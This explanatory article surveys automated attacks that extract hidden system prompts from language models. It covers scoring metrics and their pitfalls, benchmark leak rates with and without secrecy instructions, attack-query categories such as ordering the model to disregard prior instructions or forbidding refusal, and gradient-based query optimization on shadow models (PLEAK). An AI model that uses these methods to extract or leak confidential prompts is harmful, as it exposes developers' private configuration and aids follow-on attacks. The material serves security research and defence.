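# Automated and Optimization-Based Attacks That Extract System Prompts from Language Models

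## System prompts, extraction attacks and how success is scored

A system prompt is text that a developer writes to steer a language model. The application places it before the user's message each time the model answers. It may give the model a role, describe the tools it can call, fix the format of its replies or rule out certain subjects. Users normally do not see it. System prompt extraction, which many papers call prompt leaking, means recovering that text, in full or in substance, by sending messages to the application and reading the answers. A message written or computed for this purpose is an attack query. People wrote the first attack queries by hand. Since 2024, researchers have also used gradients and search to find them, and have built language models that choose, send and revise queries on their own.

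Hui, Yuan and colleagues (2024) explain in *PLEAK* that an application attaches the user's query q to the system prompt p, sends the combined text to a language model and relays the answer. The answer is r = f(p ⊕ q), where f is the model and ⊕ joins two strings end to end. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023) note in *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* that some models, such as GPT-4, keep the developer's part and the user's part formally separate, while older ones receive a single undivided string.

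In both cases the prompt is text in the same context as the question, and this is why the model can repeat it. A language model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Gu (2024) sets out the mechanism in *A Survey on Responsible Generative AI*: a component called self-attention lets every earlier position in the text contribute to the current one, the model computes a probability for each possible next token, appends the token it picks and starts again. Das, Amini and Wu (2025), in *System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, write the result as a product:

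P(r | s, q) = ∏ P(rₜ | s, q, r₁, …, rₜ₋₁)

Here s is the system prompt, q is the query, r is the answer, and the product runs over the answer's tokens. The model can follow instructions in s only because every factor depends on s, and the same dependence is enough for it to copy s word by word. The model has no internal permission check that allows the first use and blocks the second. Whether it copies s depends on its training and on q, so an extraction attack searches for a q that makes copying probable.

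What a developer can lose from a leaked prompt depends on what it contains. Das and colleagues list private instructions, internal guidelines, user roles and the configuration of safety rules. Zhang and colleagues note that the underlying model is often publicly available, so a competitor who has the prompt can more or less reproduce the product. Hui and colleagues counted 7,165 applications on Poe, a platform that hosts chatbots built this way, and found that the developers of 3,945 (55%) had set the prompt to confidential. A recovered prompt also shows what the model refuses and which exceptions it allows, and Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Just Ask* that an attacker can use this knowledge to plan the next attack.

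The first extraction attacks used handcrafted queries. In 2022 Perez and Ribeiro tested such queries on GPT-3 and divided attacks on prompted models into two kinds. In goal hijacking, the attacker makes the model drop its task and do something else, and in prompt leaking, the attacker makes it print its instructions. The *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023) still uses this division. In February 2023 Kevin Liu posted on Twitter what he took to be the entire prompt of Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot. *LeakAgent* (Nie, Wang and colleagues, 2024) cites this case to show how a leak can harm a developer. Zhang and colleagues pointed out that people who publish such finds rarely have the true prompt to compare with. They therefore gave models prompts that they already had, and measured how many they could recover with five handwritten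 queries and 100 paraphrases of these by GPT-4. Hui and colleagues objected that writing queries by hand does not scale and often fails, so they generated them with an optimization procedure. Nie and colleagues then trained a language model to write the queries, and Zheng and colleagues had a coding agent run the whole attack.

### What the attacker can reach

White-box access means access to a model's weights and gradients. An attacker can use these to estimate how changing any token of the query would alter the probability of the desired output, and so improve the query step by step. Black-box access means the attacker can only send inputs and see outputs, which is the realistic case for a deployed application. Zhang and colleagues also limit the attacker to about 100 messages per service, with the conversation reset after each message.

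Black-box settings also differ in how much of the model's output the attacker can see. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), who introduce the ExtraHerO attack in *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, represent whatever the service does to the model's text before the user sees it as a function. This function changes nothing in a plain chatbot, but in an agent that operates a phone or web browser it may pass on the final action and discard the reasoning around it, leaving the attacker far less text to work from.

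A third position combines the first two. The attacker runs a shadow model, a local stand-in for the target, and gives it system prompts from some collection. The attacker then uses the shadow model's gradients to find a query that makes it repeat those prompts, and sends the finished query to the real application. Hui and colleagues use this method and call their attack "closed-box" because they never access the target's weights. Nie and colleagues list the same attack as white-box because it requires gradients. Both labels are defensible, since the attacker has white-box access to the stand-in and black-box access to the target. Many applications run on openly available models, so the shadow model may even be identical to the one behind the target, and the main experiments in *PLEAK* assume that the two share an architecture. Even with the weights, the attacker still has to extract the system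 prompt through the public interface, because it is stored on the operator's server.

### The scores

Exact match, the strictest measure, is the share of trials in which the output equals the true prompt. Substring match also counts outputs that contain the whole prompt unbroken, with other text before or after it. Definitions vary in small ways that matter when comparing papers. Hui and colleagues strip punctuation before both tests, whereas Das and colleagues do not. Zhang and colleagues use "exact match" for a looser test, which requires only that every sentence of the prompt appear somewhere in the attacker's guess. They chose it because models often open with a friendly phrase or number the lines, and a reader can still recognize the prompt in either case.

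ROUGE-L, a score from research on automatic summaries, gives credit for partial recovery. It uses the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of words that occurs in both the true prompt and the output in the same order, with gaps allowed. Recall (R) is the length of that series divided by the length of the true prompt, and precision (P) is its length divided by the length of the output. The F-score is their harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R). Zhang and colleagues count a prompt as approximately extracted if recall reaches 90%.

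Edit similarity is based on the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the output into the prompt, scaled so that 1 means the two are identical. Hui and colleagues report a related metric, extended edit distance, for which lower scores are better and 0 means perfect recovery. Nie and colleagues compare the prompt with a sliding window of the output, so extra text around a leaked prompt has little effect on the score.

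Embedding similarity uses a separate model to turn each text into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, a·b / (‖a‖‖b‖), which can in theory range from −1 to 1. Das and colleagues count an extraction as successful if it scores 0.9 or more.

An invented twelve-word prompt shows how the text-based scores behave: "You are a cooking assistant. Suggest only vegetarian recipes. Never name brands." Four hypothetical attacks on it produce four different outputs. The scores in the table leave out capitals and punctuation, and edit similarity is 1 minus the number of word edits divided by the number of words in the longer text.

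| Output | Exact match | Substring match | ROUGE-L recall | ROUGE-L F-score | Edit similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure, here are my instructions:" followed by the whole prompt | no | yes | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| "You are a cooking assistant. Never suggest vegetarian recipes. Only name brands." | no | no | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| "You are a cooking assistant." | no | no | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.42 |
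| "I help with cooking. I recommend meatless meals and leave out product names." | no | no | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The first output contains the whole prompt, but it fails exact match and has a lower edit similarity than the second output, which rearranges the prompt's twelve words into the opposite instructions. A sliding window would fix this, because one twelve-word stretch of the first output matches the prompt perfectly. The third output is a stock opening that an attacker could almost have guessed. The fourth would reveal almost everything to a competitor but scores close to zero.

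Published scores for the same attack can differ this much depending on the metric. Hui and colleagues used handcrafted queries to try to extract a collection of ChatGPT role descriptions from OPT, an open model from Meta, and the attack scored 0.579 on substring match and 0.000 on exact match. Zhang and colleagues tested 153 prompts of this type and, with the smallest Llama-2 chat model, extracted 14.4% by their exact criterion and 76.5% by their approximate one. A reported success rate therefore means little unless the reader knows which metric produced it. The metrics in use have hardly changed. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026), a paper on a defence, still reports substring match, exact match, cosine similarity and ROUGE.

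### Where shared words mislead

Li and colleagues built an example to show that word overlap does not always reflect how much of a prompt's content has been recovered. Their target sentence tells an agent to access the user's calendar, identify upcoming meetings and generate a summary of scheduled events. One candidate text repeats the sentence but tells the agent to refuse each of the three actions. Another uses different wording and a tagged format but keeps the instruction to look up future appointments and give a short overview.

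| Score (0 to 100) | Reversed meaning | Reformatted, meaning kept |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU (shared short runs of words) | 59.11 | 2.54 |
| ROUGE-L | 84.00 | 27.27 |
| METEOR (matched words, with some allowance for variants) | 93.79 | 25.30 |
| BERTScore (similarity of word vectors) | 96.72 | 86.53 |

If "user's" counts as two tokens, the target has 22 tokens and the reversed version has 28. The reversed version keeps all of the target's tokens except "should" in order, so 21 match and the score is 2 × 21 / (22 + 28) = 0.84. Recall is 21/22, or 95%, so the reversed text would also pass the 90% threshold that Zhang and colleagues set for an approximate match. Negations are short, so adding them has little effect on a score that weighs all words equally.

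This is a single constructed pair of sentences, from researchers who go on to propose their own score, and it doesn't show how often real outputs reverse a prompt's meaning. They probably seldom do. Low scores for accurate paraphrases are a more practical worry, because many models describe their instructions instead of quoting them. Zheng and colleagues classed only 2% of the texts they recovered as verbatim. ROUGE-L and edit similarity will understate what an attacker has learned from such paraphrases, and will overstate it when outputs are full of stock phrases.

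Li and colleagues propose structural keyword matching as a remedy. They list the terms that carry the prompt's substance (the assistant's identity, the names of its functions, its constraints) and compute the share of them that the extraction contains. This handles reformatting well, but it measures recall and does not penalize invented content. In one of their examples, the text that ExtraHerO recovered from a warehouse inventory bot scores 100 on keywords, although it also includes instructions to consider supplier reliability, quality control and regulatory compliance, none of which the true prompt mentions.

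They also measure functionality and adversarial utility. Functionality compares a model's answers under the extracted prompt with its answers under the true one. Adversarial utility is how much more often a later attack succeeds when the attacker has the extracted prompt. Both are closer than resemblance to what matters to someone who wants to copy a product or break into it. However, functionality depends on the test questions, and ordinary questions may never trigger a rule that the extraction missed. Adversarial utility depends on which later attack is used.

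### Why unrelated prompts look similar

Embedding similarity can recognize a paraphrased prompt because it compares meaning rather than exact wording. However, failed extractions do not score 0, so a score of 0.5 does not mean that half the prompt was recovered.

One vector has to represent everything about a text, including its language, register, genre and subject. Two system prompts for unrelated products are both short English texts that tell an assistant how to behave, and they often open alike, so their vectors are similar even when their content differs. Embedding models also tend to place their vectors in one part of the available space, which raises the cosine similarity of almost any pair of texts. Nie and colleagues stopped using the measure because it gave overly high scores to outputs that did not resemble the prompt. They do not publish a baseline, such as the average score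 of two randomly chosen prompts, which would be the most useful figure to report alongside any embedding result.

Tables published by Li and colleagues suggest that similarity scores can be high even when an attack recovers little of the system prompt. They tested output2prompt, which infers the prompt from the application's ordinary answers. Across 150 prompts, it recovered an average of 0.34% of the structural keywords, but its sentence-level embedding similarity averaged 41 out of 100 and its BERTScore averaged 70. For an inventory bot, a one-line offer to help with stock queries scored 30. Another attack obtained only an empty report form in the bot's output format, with "N/A" in the fields and a remark that the information was missing. This scored 82.91, compared with 85.24 for ExtraHerO's long and largely correct reconstruction.

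A threshold can exclude such cases only if someone has checked where it should be set. Das and colleagues took their threshold of 0.9 from the results in *PLEAK*, where most cases exceeded it. Their definition of success is therefore based on what an earlier attack usually achieved, which does not show whether a text scoring 0.9 reveals the prompt. Scores also depend on the embedding model. Zheng and colleagues use one from OpenAI, while *Red-Teaming Coding Agents from a Tool-Invocation Perspective* (2025) uses one from Jina, so a value of 0.8 does not mean the same thing in both papers.

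### Picking the best of many outputs

Language models answer with some randomness, and most attacks send several queries, so an evaluator gets multiple outputs for each prompt and has to decide which one counts. Nie and colleagues ran an attack query ten times on each test prompt, compared all ten outputs with the true prompt and reported the highest similarity. A real attacker cannot choose the best output this way because they don't have the true prompt.

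Counting an attack as successful when any one of its tries succeeds overstates how often an attacker would identify the true prompt. If a query makes the model leak its prompt with probability p on each independent try, at least one of n tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.1 and n = 10, that is 65%, but an attacker who picked one of the ten outputs at random would be right 10% of the time. The attacker's actual success rate lies somewhere between the two, because refusals are easy to recognize and discard. It is much harder to tell a true prompt from a fluent invention, so the reported score stays well above the actual rate when the outputs include such inventions.

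Two of the earlier papers avoid the problem with selection rules that work without the true prompt. Hui and colleagues compare the outputs pairwise and keep the longest text shared by any two. Zhang and colleagues estimate a confidence for each output and submit the one with the highest. Hui and colleagues did score each rival attack on its best output, but this favoured the rivals, so the lead they report for their own method is if anything too small.

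### Scoring without the true prompt

Every score described so far requires comparison with the true prompt, which the evaluator of a deployed application doesn't have. The usual substitute is to extract the prompt several times, ideally with different queries, and measure how well the results agree. Zhang and colleagues reason that if many attempts on the same prompt lead to the same text, the model is less likely to have made it up. Zheng and colleagues average the embedding similarities between repeated extractions to get a consistency score, and use 0.7 as the threshold for success.

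Agreement between extractions rules out inventions that differ each time, but not errors that repeat. A model asked about its instructions may give the same general description of a helpful and harmless assistant whatever the query, and could do so even without a system prompt. It may also omit the same section on every attempt, in which case the extractions agree perfectly but are all incomplete. Embedding similarity can also overstate agreement, since even two loosely related texts score well above zero.

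Zheng and colleagues tested 41 commercial models. All of them passed the study's consistency threshold, but 11 named the wrong developer. Six of those 11 never gave the correct name, even after repeated attempts with different kinds of query. This shows that a model can consistently give false information about itself, although a wrong name does not make the rest of a text wrong.

Agreement between extractions can indicate accuracy if it has been calibrated against known prompts. On prompts they had set themselves, Zheng and colleagues found a correlation of 0.94 between consistency and true similarity. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model on 16,000 extractions with known answers to estimate, from the other outputs, how much of the prompt a given output contains. Its high-confidence estimates were correct more than 90% of the time for all the models shown except Alpaca-7B, where they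 were correct 80% of the time. Applying this calibration to a commercial product assumes that the product's model errs in the same way as the test models, which nobody outside the company can check. Zheng and colleagues concede that for targets without a public prompt, their score measures agreement rather than accuracy.

Human judgment is the other common way to score extraction, and its value depends on what the judges are asked. For 12 applications from OpenAI's GPT Store, Nie and colleagues showed the extracted texts to researchers outside their team and asked whether each text was related to the application. A reasonable guess based on the application's name and public description would also be related, so a "yes" does not establish that the text came from the hidden prompt.

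Some evaluators use a reference text from an unofficial source. *Red-Teaming Coding Agents from a Tool-Invocation Perspective* studies programming assistants whose makers keep the prompts private, and scores its extractions against copies in an unofficial repository, which it calls a "credible approximation". If such a copy came from an earlier extraction, a high score may mean that both attacks produced the same mistake. The company may also have rewritten its prompt since someone posted the copy, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that the attack failed.

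## Fixed sets of attack queries tested on known prompts

The simplest way to automate extraction is to write a list of attack queries once and send all of them to every target. To measure how well this works, experimenters install system prompts that they already have, so that they can compare each answer with the true text. A script opens a new conversation, sends one query, scores the answer and moves on to the next combination of prompt, query and model. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Raccoon*, define the success rate of a query a, when the model has no defence, as

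ASR(a) = (1/|D|) Σ Eval(d, f(d, a))

Here D is the set of system prompts, d is one of them, f(d, a) is the model's answer to query a under prompt d, and the sum runs over D. Eval is 1 if the answer is close enough to d and 0 otherwise. The next query never depends on earlier answers, so every model gets the same test.

### Eleven models and 105 queries

In a study first posted in 2023, Zhang and colleagues took system prompts from three public collections: task instructions generated by a language model, opening messages that people sent to ChatGPT and shared on the website ShareGPT, and 153 role descriptions, such as a food critic or a Python interpreter. Only the role descriptions look much like the prompt of a real product. One of the ShareGPT messages, for example, is a request for a haiku about a programming language.

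They tested 500 of the task instructions. They report 200 test prompts for ShareGPT, but their success rates come in increments of 0.2 percentage points, which fits a sample of 500. *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2024) also gives the ShareGPT sample size as 500.

Later papers call both of these works "Zhang et al." Yiming Zhang, Nicholas Carlini and Daphne Ippolito send attack queries that ask for the prompt, whereas output2prompt, by Collin Zhang, John Morris and Vitaly Shmatikov, sends only ordinary questions and has a trained model infer the prompt from the answers. The year in a citation doesn't settle which work it means, because Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov cite the attack-query study as "Zhang et al., 2024", while Wang and colleagues cite it under an earlier title as a 2023 paper by Zhang and Ippolito. Readers who find the name in a table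 of results have to check whether the method sends attack queries.

The five handwritten queries in the attack-query study are different ways of requesting everything the model has seen so far. The researchers developed them on 400 prompts kept separate from the test prompts. Sending these queries and the 100 paraphrases to GPT-4 costs less than a dollar per prompt, but the total adds up over thousands of prompts, so the researchers sent GPT-4 only the 15 queries that had worked best during development. This was a seventh of the number sent to the other models, so GPT-4's figures may be somewhat low.

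The attack submits one guess per prompt. For six of the eleven models, the table gives the percentage of guesses that matched every sentence of the prompt (exact match) and the percentage that matched 90% of its tokens (approximate match).

| Prompts and criterion | Alpaca-7B | Vicuna-1.3 33B | Llama-2-chat 7B | Llama-2-chat 70B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task instructions, exact | 45.0 | 88.6 | 84.0 | 88.0 | 74.6 | 70.0 |
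| Task instructions, approximate | 53.6 | 97.8 | 99.4 | 99.8 | 95.8 | 76.2 |
| ShareGPT messages, exact | 41.0 | 46.6 | 35.4 | 43.2 | 40.8 | 52.0 |
| ShareGPT messages, approximate | 72.4 | 85.4 | 85.2 | 91.8 | 85.6 | 87.6 |
| Role descriptions, exact | 60.1 | 71.9 | 14.4 | 47.7 | 24.8 | 68.0 |
| Role descriptions, approximate | 77.8 | 97.4 | 76.5 | 94.1 | 81.0 | 94.1 |
| Average, exact | 48.7 | 69.0 | 44.6 | 59.6 | 46.7 | 63.3 |
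| Average, approximate | 67.9 | 93.5 | 87.0 | 95.2 | 87.5 | 86.0 |

Part of the gap between the two criteria comes from trivial changes. One extraction from GPT-4 failed the exact test only because it had "given" where the prompt had "provided".

GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the Llama-2 chat models leaked about as much of their system prompts as Vicuna, even though their input has a marked boundary between the developer's text and the user's text and Vicuna's does not. In principle, this boundary lets a model distinguish the system prompt from a request to print it.

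Zhang and colleagues also looked for properties that predict leakage and found little. Across eleven models, the correlation between a model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and the share of prompts it leaked was 0.28, which could easily be chance with so few models. Longer prompts were very slightly harder to extract (a correlation of −0.07). Making the models' answers more random lowered the approximate rates by at most 12 points on the three models tested, and often by almost nothing.

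An extracted prompt can also help identify the model behind a service. The attacker gives the prompt to several candidate models, asks them and the service the same questions, and picks the candidate whose answers share the most wording with the service's. On 60 simulated services built on six models, this method identified the right model 71.7% of the time, compared with about 17% for random guessing.

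### Deciding which output is genuine

An attacker who sends all 105 queries has no true prompt to compare the answers with. A high leak rate is much less useful to them unless they can tell a real extraction from plausible text that the model made up.

The classifier that Zhang and colleagues built for this purpose relies on agreement among the answers. To train it, they ran the attack on their development prompts, where they had the true text, and went through these steps:

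1. They put all the extractions of one prompt in random order and joined them into a single text, with a separator between neighbours.
2. They computed what share of the true prompt's tokens the first extraction in the row contained.
3. They fine-tuned DeBERTa, a language model suited to analysing text rather than writing it, to predict that share from the joined text. The training penalized the square of the error.
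4. They repeated this with many different orders, which gave 16,000 training examples.

The model thus learns to judge the extraction in first place by what the others contain. In a real attack, where the true prompt is missing, the attacker puts extraction eᵢ first, shuffles the rest, reads off the prediction, and averages over eight shuffles so that the order has little influence:

P(eᵢ) = E_π[ f(eᵢ | π(eⱼ≠ᵢ)) ]

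Here f is the trained model and π is a random order of the other extractions. The attacker computes P for every extraction, submits the one with the highest P, and treats the guess as reliable if P is above 90%.

P estimates how much of the prompt the guess contains, and the researchers use it as if it were the probability that the extraction succeeded. But a guess can contain most of the prompt and still get an instruction wrong. One test prompt included an instruction to label a number "Good" if it was greater than or equal to 0.5. The extraction omitted "or equal to" and still contained 90.9% of the tokens. A perfectly accurate classifier would give it a P of 0.909, and the attacker would accept a text with a wrong rule.

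Precision, the share of accepted guesses that are correct, was above 90% for five of the six models in the main results and about 80% for Alpaca-7B. It changed little when the researchers moved the threshold.

These figures are less impressive than they look, because most guesses were correct before the classifier rejected any. For nine of the eleven models, at least 86% of guesses were approximate matches on average, so accepting every guess would already have given a precision of 86% or more, assuming that "correct" here means an approximate match, as the classifier's training suggests. With Alpaca-7B, about a third of the guesses were wrong, so the classifier had more wrong guesses to reject, and it raised precision from roughly 68% to 80%.

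A classifier that picks out correct guesses is less precise on harder targets, where fewer of the guesses are correct. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it accepts 90% of correct guesses and 30% of wrong ones. If 90% of all guesses are correct, its precision is 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.03), or 96%. If only 20% are correct, its precision falls to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.24), or 43%. A well-defended application is more like the second case, but the published precision comes from undefended models.

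Extractions that agree with each other may also fail to show why they differ from a reference text. In March 2024 Zhang and colleagues extracted the system prompt of Claude 3 Sonnet in several languages and got the same content each time. An employee of Anthropic, Claude's developer, had posted a version of the prompt online. The extractions lacked three of its sentences, on contested opinions, stereotypes and controversial topics, and had an extra one about links and videos. The researchers think it plausible that Anthropic had changed the prompt in the meantime. The extra sentence fits that explanation, but consistent extractions alone could not rule out that the model omitted the same three sentences every time.

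### Raccoon: the same queries with and without a defence

The models in the main 2023 experiment had no instruction to keep their prompts secret. Wang and colleagues tested models with and without such an instruction in Raccoon, a benchmark whose queries other researchers were still using as a baseline in 2026.

To get prompts from real products, the researchers collected links to more than 48,000 GPTs, the custom chatbots that people build on ChatGPT. They drew 200 at random and obtained the prompts of 197 by hand. Errors in these copies would not distort the scores, because the researchers installed the copies as system prompts and compared the answers with those same copies.

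Two of the researchers wrote at least five queries for each of 14 categories. They dropped the ones that failed in preliminary runs and kept three per category, 42 in all. Several categories change the model's supposed situation, for example through a fictional scenario without rules or an order to disregard earlier instructions. Another large group disguises the request by encoding it, splitting it up, switching languages or surrounding it with irrelevant tasks. Others constrain the answer by prescribing how it should begin or forbidding a refusal. The researchers also combined five categories in pairs to make ten compound queries.

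For the defended condition, they gathered 14 texts that tell a model to protect its instructions, taken from Twitter, GitHub and the GPTs themselves. They left the defence text out of the comparison and counted an extraction as successful if ROUGE-L recall exceeded 80%, a more lenient threshold than the earlier study's 90%.

The table shows the percentage of the 197 prompts that the most successful query extracted. The defended figures are averages over the 14 defence texts.

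| Model | Single query, no defence | Single query, defended | Compound query, no defence | Compound query, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70b-chat | 95 | 90 | 92 | 90 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 94 | 92 | 93 | 90 |
| Gemini-Pro | 95 | 60 | 87 | 80 |
| GPT-3.5 (0613) | 91 | 61 | 91 | 77 |
| GPT-3.5 (1106) | 84 | 26 | 88 | 53 |
| GPT-3.5 (0125) | 94 | 57 | 92 | 71 |
| GPT-4 (1106) | 99 | 3 | 96 | 5 |

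Each figure without a defence is the result of one query that the researchers sent to all 197 prompts. For the defended columns, they chose the best query for each defence text and then averaged the results, so different queries may have contributed. They did not use the true text to choose the best query for each prompt, which would have inflated the rates much more. An attacker who sent all 42 queries to each application might extract more.

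GPT-4 had the highest leak rate without a defence and by far the lowest with one. Wang and colleagues found that models that are better at following instructions, as measured by AlpacaEval 2.0, leak more when undefended. This makes sense if an attack query is just another instruction. But the developer's order to keep the prompt secret is also an instruction, and GPT-4 almost always followed it. Instruction-following alone does not explain the pattern, because the defence texts made little difference to Llama-2 and Mixtral. The researchers suspect that OpenAI had given its November 2023 models stronger safety training.

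The results for the three versions of GPT-3.5 fit this suspicion. They also show that a score can quickly go out of date and that a newer version can be less safe than the one before it. The best single queries extracted 61% of defended prompts from the June version, 26% from the November version, and 57% from the version of the following January.

Queries that prescribe the start of the answer or hide the request among other tasks worked on all seven models. Queries that make the model solve a small puzzle first, such as assembling the request from pieces, worked only on GPT-4, probably because the other models could not follow them. Compound queries are also harder to follow, but against a defence the best of them beat the best single query on Gemini-Pro and all the OpenAI models. Longer defence texts protected better than shorter ones, mainly on GPT-4 and the November version of GPT-3.5.

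The comparison is slightly uneven because the researchers picked the categories for the ten compound queries by how well each had worked on GPT-4. Those queries therefore suit GPT-4 better than a neutral list would. Their average success without a defence was highest on GPT-4, at 66%.

### Three queries on newer models

Das and colleagues' test framework, SPE-LLM, uses a much shorter list of three queries. One gives the model step-by-step instructions, another shows it examples of wanted and unwanted answers, and the third places the request between harmless questions and ends with a reminder about the form of the answer. All three are designed to make the model return only its system prompt, without a greeting or heading.

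The prompts came from three collections: 1,250 short synthetic prompts, the first 200 of a set of about 283,000 longer synthetic ones, and 254 short ChatGPT role descriptions. The table shows the percentage of prompts that the least and most successful of the three queries extracted from undefended models. Success means an embedding similarity of at least 0.9, so the rates are not comparable with those in the two tables above.

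| Model | Short synthetic | Longer synthetic | Role descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 (8B) | 92.1–99.0 | 67.5–93.0 | 67.3–98.0 |
| Falcon-3 (7B) | 87.3–95.2 | 53.5–75.5 | 81.8–85.1 |
| Gemma-2 (9B) | 75.6–87.8 | 78.6–89.4 | 68.0–83.5 |
| GPT-4 | 86.0–98.5 | 45.5–87.0 | 96.9–99.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 44.5–67.5 | 63.0–80.0 | 28.7–40.9 |

The row for Gemma-2 needs caution because the researchers' references instead list TxGemma, a variant for work on medical therapies.

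On Gemma-2 and GPT-4.1, two of the five models Das and colleagues studied, long system prompts leaked more often than either collection of short ones with all three attack queries. This contradicts their conclusion that short prompts are more vulnerable on every model. The collections also differ in style and source, so the results for the other three models don't isolate the effect of length either.

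They also suggest that newer models resist better, since GPT-4.1 had lower similarity scores than GPT-4. For the best query, the drop is large on role descriptions, from about 99% to 41%, but small on the longer prompts, from 87% to 80%. On the longer prompts, however, the step-by-step query did much better on GPT-4.1 (80%) than on GPT-4 (45.5%). Adding an instruction to protect the prompt reduced every rate on both models to 0%, which agrees with Raccoon's result for GPT-4.

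The comparison with earlier attacks is the weakest part of the study. On the role descriptions, the step-by-step query reached an exact match rate of 0.874 on Llama and 0.715 on Falcon, compared with 0.728 and 0.595 for the optimized queries from *PLEAK* and 0.004 and 0.000 for the handwritten queries of Zhang and colleagues. But Das and colleagues copied the figures for the earlier attacks from the *PLEAK* paper, which had tested older Llama and Falcon models. Exact match also favours a query that asks for the prompt and nothing else, because it allows no other text in the answer. The handwritten queries make no such request, so an answer that gives the whole prompt after a friendly opening counts as a failure.

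### A lower bound on what an attacker can do

Zhang and colleagues describe their rates as a lower bound on what a dedicated attacker could achieve, because a dedicated attacker can send far more queries and choose them strategically. The bound is easy to obtain, and anyone can repeat the test on another model. But it applies only to the model as tested. A product built on the same model may leak much less if its developer has added a defence that works, as GPT-4's drop from 99% to 3% in Raccoon shows.

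A low rate is harder to interpret than a high one. The 3% for GPT-4 is the rate for the best of 42 queries, averaged over the defence texts, and nobody wrote those queries with a particular defence in mind. The choice of query can matter a lot even without a defence. When Das and colleagues tested three queries on GPT-4 with the same longer prompts, the extraction rates were 45.5%, 60% and 87%. Without the best query, they would have reported 60% as the highest rate, with no sign in the data that a better query existed. An untried query might likewise do better than 87%.

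An attacker with a specific target can look for a query that works on it, either by rewording a refused query and trying again or by using what they know about the underlying model. Zhang and colleagues tested neither strategy but expected both to extract more.

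## Queries optimized by gradient on a shadow model

A program can search for better attack queries by trying to increase the probability that the model would answer with its own system prompt. This probability changes a little with every word of the query, and anyone with the model's weights can compute both it and its gradient. A yes-or-no success score is little help because almost every query fails at first and all failures score the same.

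Hui and colleagues built their attack, PLEAK, on this probability. They call it the first automated prompt leaking attack, but *Coercing LLMs to do and reveal (almost) anything* (Geiping, Shu and colleagues, 2024) described a similar one three months earlier, in February 2024. Geiping, Shu and colleagues used an existing optimizer to find a query that made a Llama-2 chat model repeat arbitrary system prompts, even though its instructions forbade this. They optimized the query on the model they attacked, and presented it as one example in a survey of many kinds of attack. Hui and colleagues designed PLEAK for applications where the attacker cannot access the model's internals, and tested it on five collections of prompts.

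### The loss

Let D be the set of shadow prompts, the system prompts that the attacker gives to the shadow model. For each shadow prompt p, the program places a candidate query q after it and computes the probability that the shadow model answers with p. The loss of the query is

L(q) = − Σ (1/n) log ∏ Pr(pᵢ | p ⊕ q, p₁, …, pᵢ₋₁)

The sum runs over the prompts in D, n is the number of tokens in p, and the product runs over those tokens, p₁ to pₙ. A lower loss means the model is more likely to repeat its prompt. Dividing by n keeps long prompts from dominating the sum.

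Suppose D contains a single prompt of two tokens, and with some query the model gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8. Their product is 0.4, which has a natural logarithm of −0.916. Halving this and reversing the sign gives a loss of 0.458. If another query raises both probabilities to 0.9, the loss falls to 0.105.

Because the loss is averaged over the prompt's n tokens, a low loss does not guarantee a complete copy. If every token has a probability of 0.99, the loss is 0.010 for a prompt of any length. But a model that samples each token with these probabilities would reproduce a full 23-token prompt 79% of the time and a full 190-token prompt only 15% of the time.

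### Choosing tokens

An optimizer normally lowers a loss by making many small changes in the direction given by the gradient. A query consists of discrete tokens, so it cannot be changed gradually. The model represents each token as a vector of numbers, called an embedding, and the gradient gives the direction in which to move that vector. But a small move produces a vector that matches no token, and the attacker can only send text. Trying every query is also impossible, because Llama-2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁵⁴ queries of 12 tokens.

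The usual solution alternates between computing gradients on the embeddings and choosing real tokens. It is older than attacks on chatbots. Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AutoPrompt*, used it for a harmless purpose, to find words that make a language model classify film reviews correctly when they are added to the review. PLEAK uses the same first-order approximation to estimate the effect of replacing one token:

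L(e′) ≈ L(e) + (e′ − e) · ∇L(e)

Here e is the embedding of the current token, e′ is the embedding of a possible replacement, and ∇L(e) is the gradient of the loss at e. Only the product e′ · ∇L(e) depends on the replacement, so once the program has the gradient, it can rank the whole vocabulary by computing one such product per token, without running the model again.

The approximation is reliable for small changes, but swapping a token is a large change. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the current loss is 2.0 and the estimates for three replacements are 1.2, 1.5 and 1.9, while their true losses are 2.1, 1.4 and 1.8. A program that relied on the estimates alone would pick the first replacement and make the query worse. PLEAK therefore uses the estimates only to make a shortlist of k tokens, and then computes the true loss for each.

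According to Shin and colleagues, making a shortlist takes about one forward and one backward pass through the model. Checking it takes k more forward passes. For a 12-token query and a k of 100, one of the values they tried, the program has to check 1,200 candidate queries in full, compared with 384,000 if it tried every token in Llama-2's vocabulary at every position.

In PLEAK, the search for one query goes as follows:

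1. The program starts from random tokens, although the attacker can also supply a sentence.
2. It makes a shortlist of replacements for each position and removes tokens of an unwanted type, such as words that are not English.
3. It computes the true loss for every remaining candidate at every position.
4. It makes the single replacement with the lowest loss and goes back to step 2, until the loss stops falling.

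The search can get stuck at a local optimum, a query that can't be improved by replacing any single token, even if changing two tokens together would improve it.

### The opening words first

Hui and colleagues added incremental search to make such dead ends less likely. The program first looks for a query that makes the shadow model output only the first few tokens of each shadow prompt. It then increases the number of tokens by a fixed step and searches again from the query it just found, repeating this until it covers the longest prompt.

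The opening matters most because a model that has already copied the first words of a text tends to keep copying. The loss above can hide the difficulty of getting the model to start, because it computes the probability of each token as if the model had already written all the earlier ones correctly.

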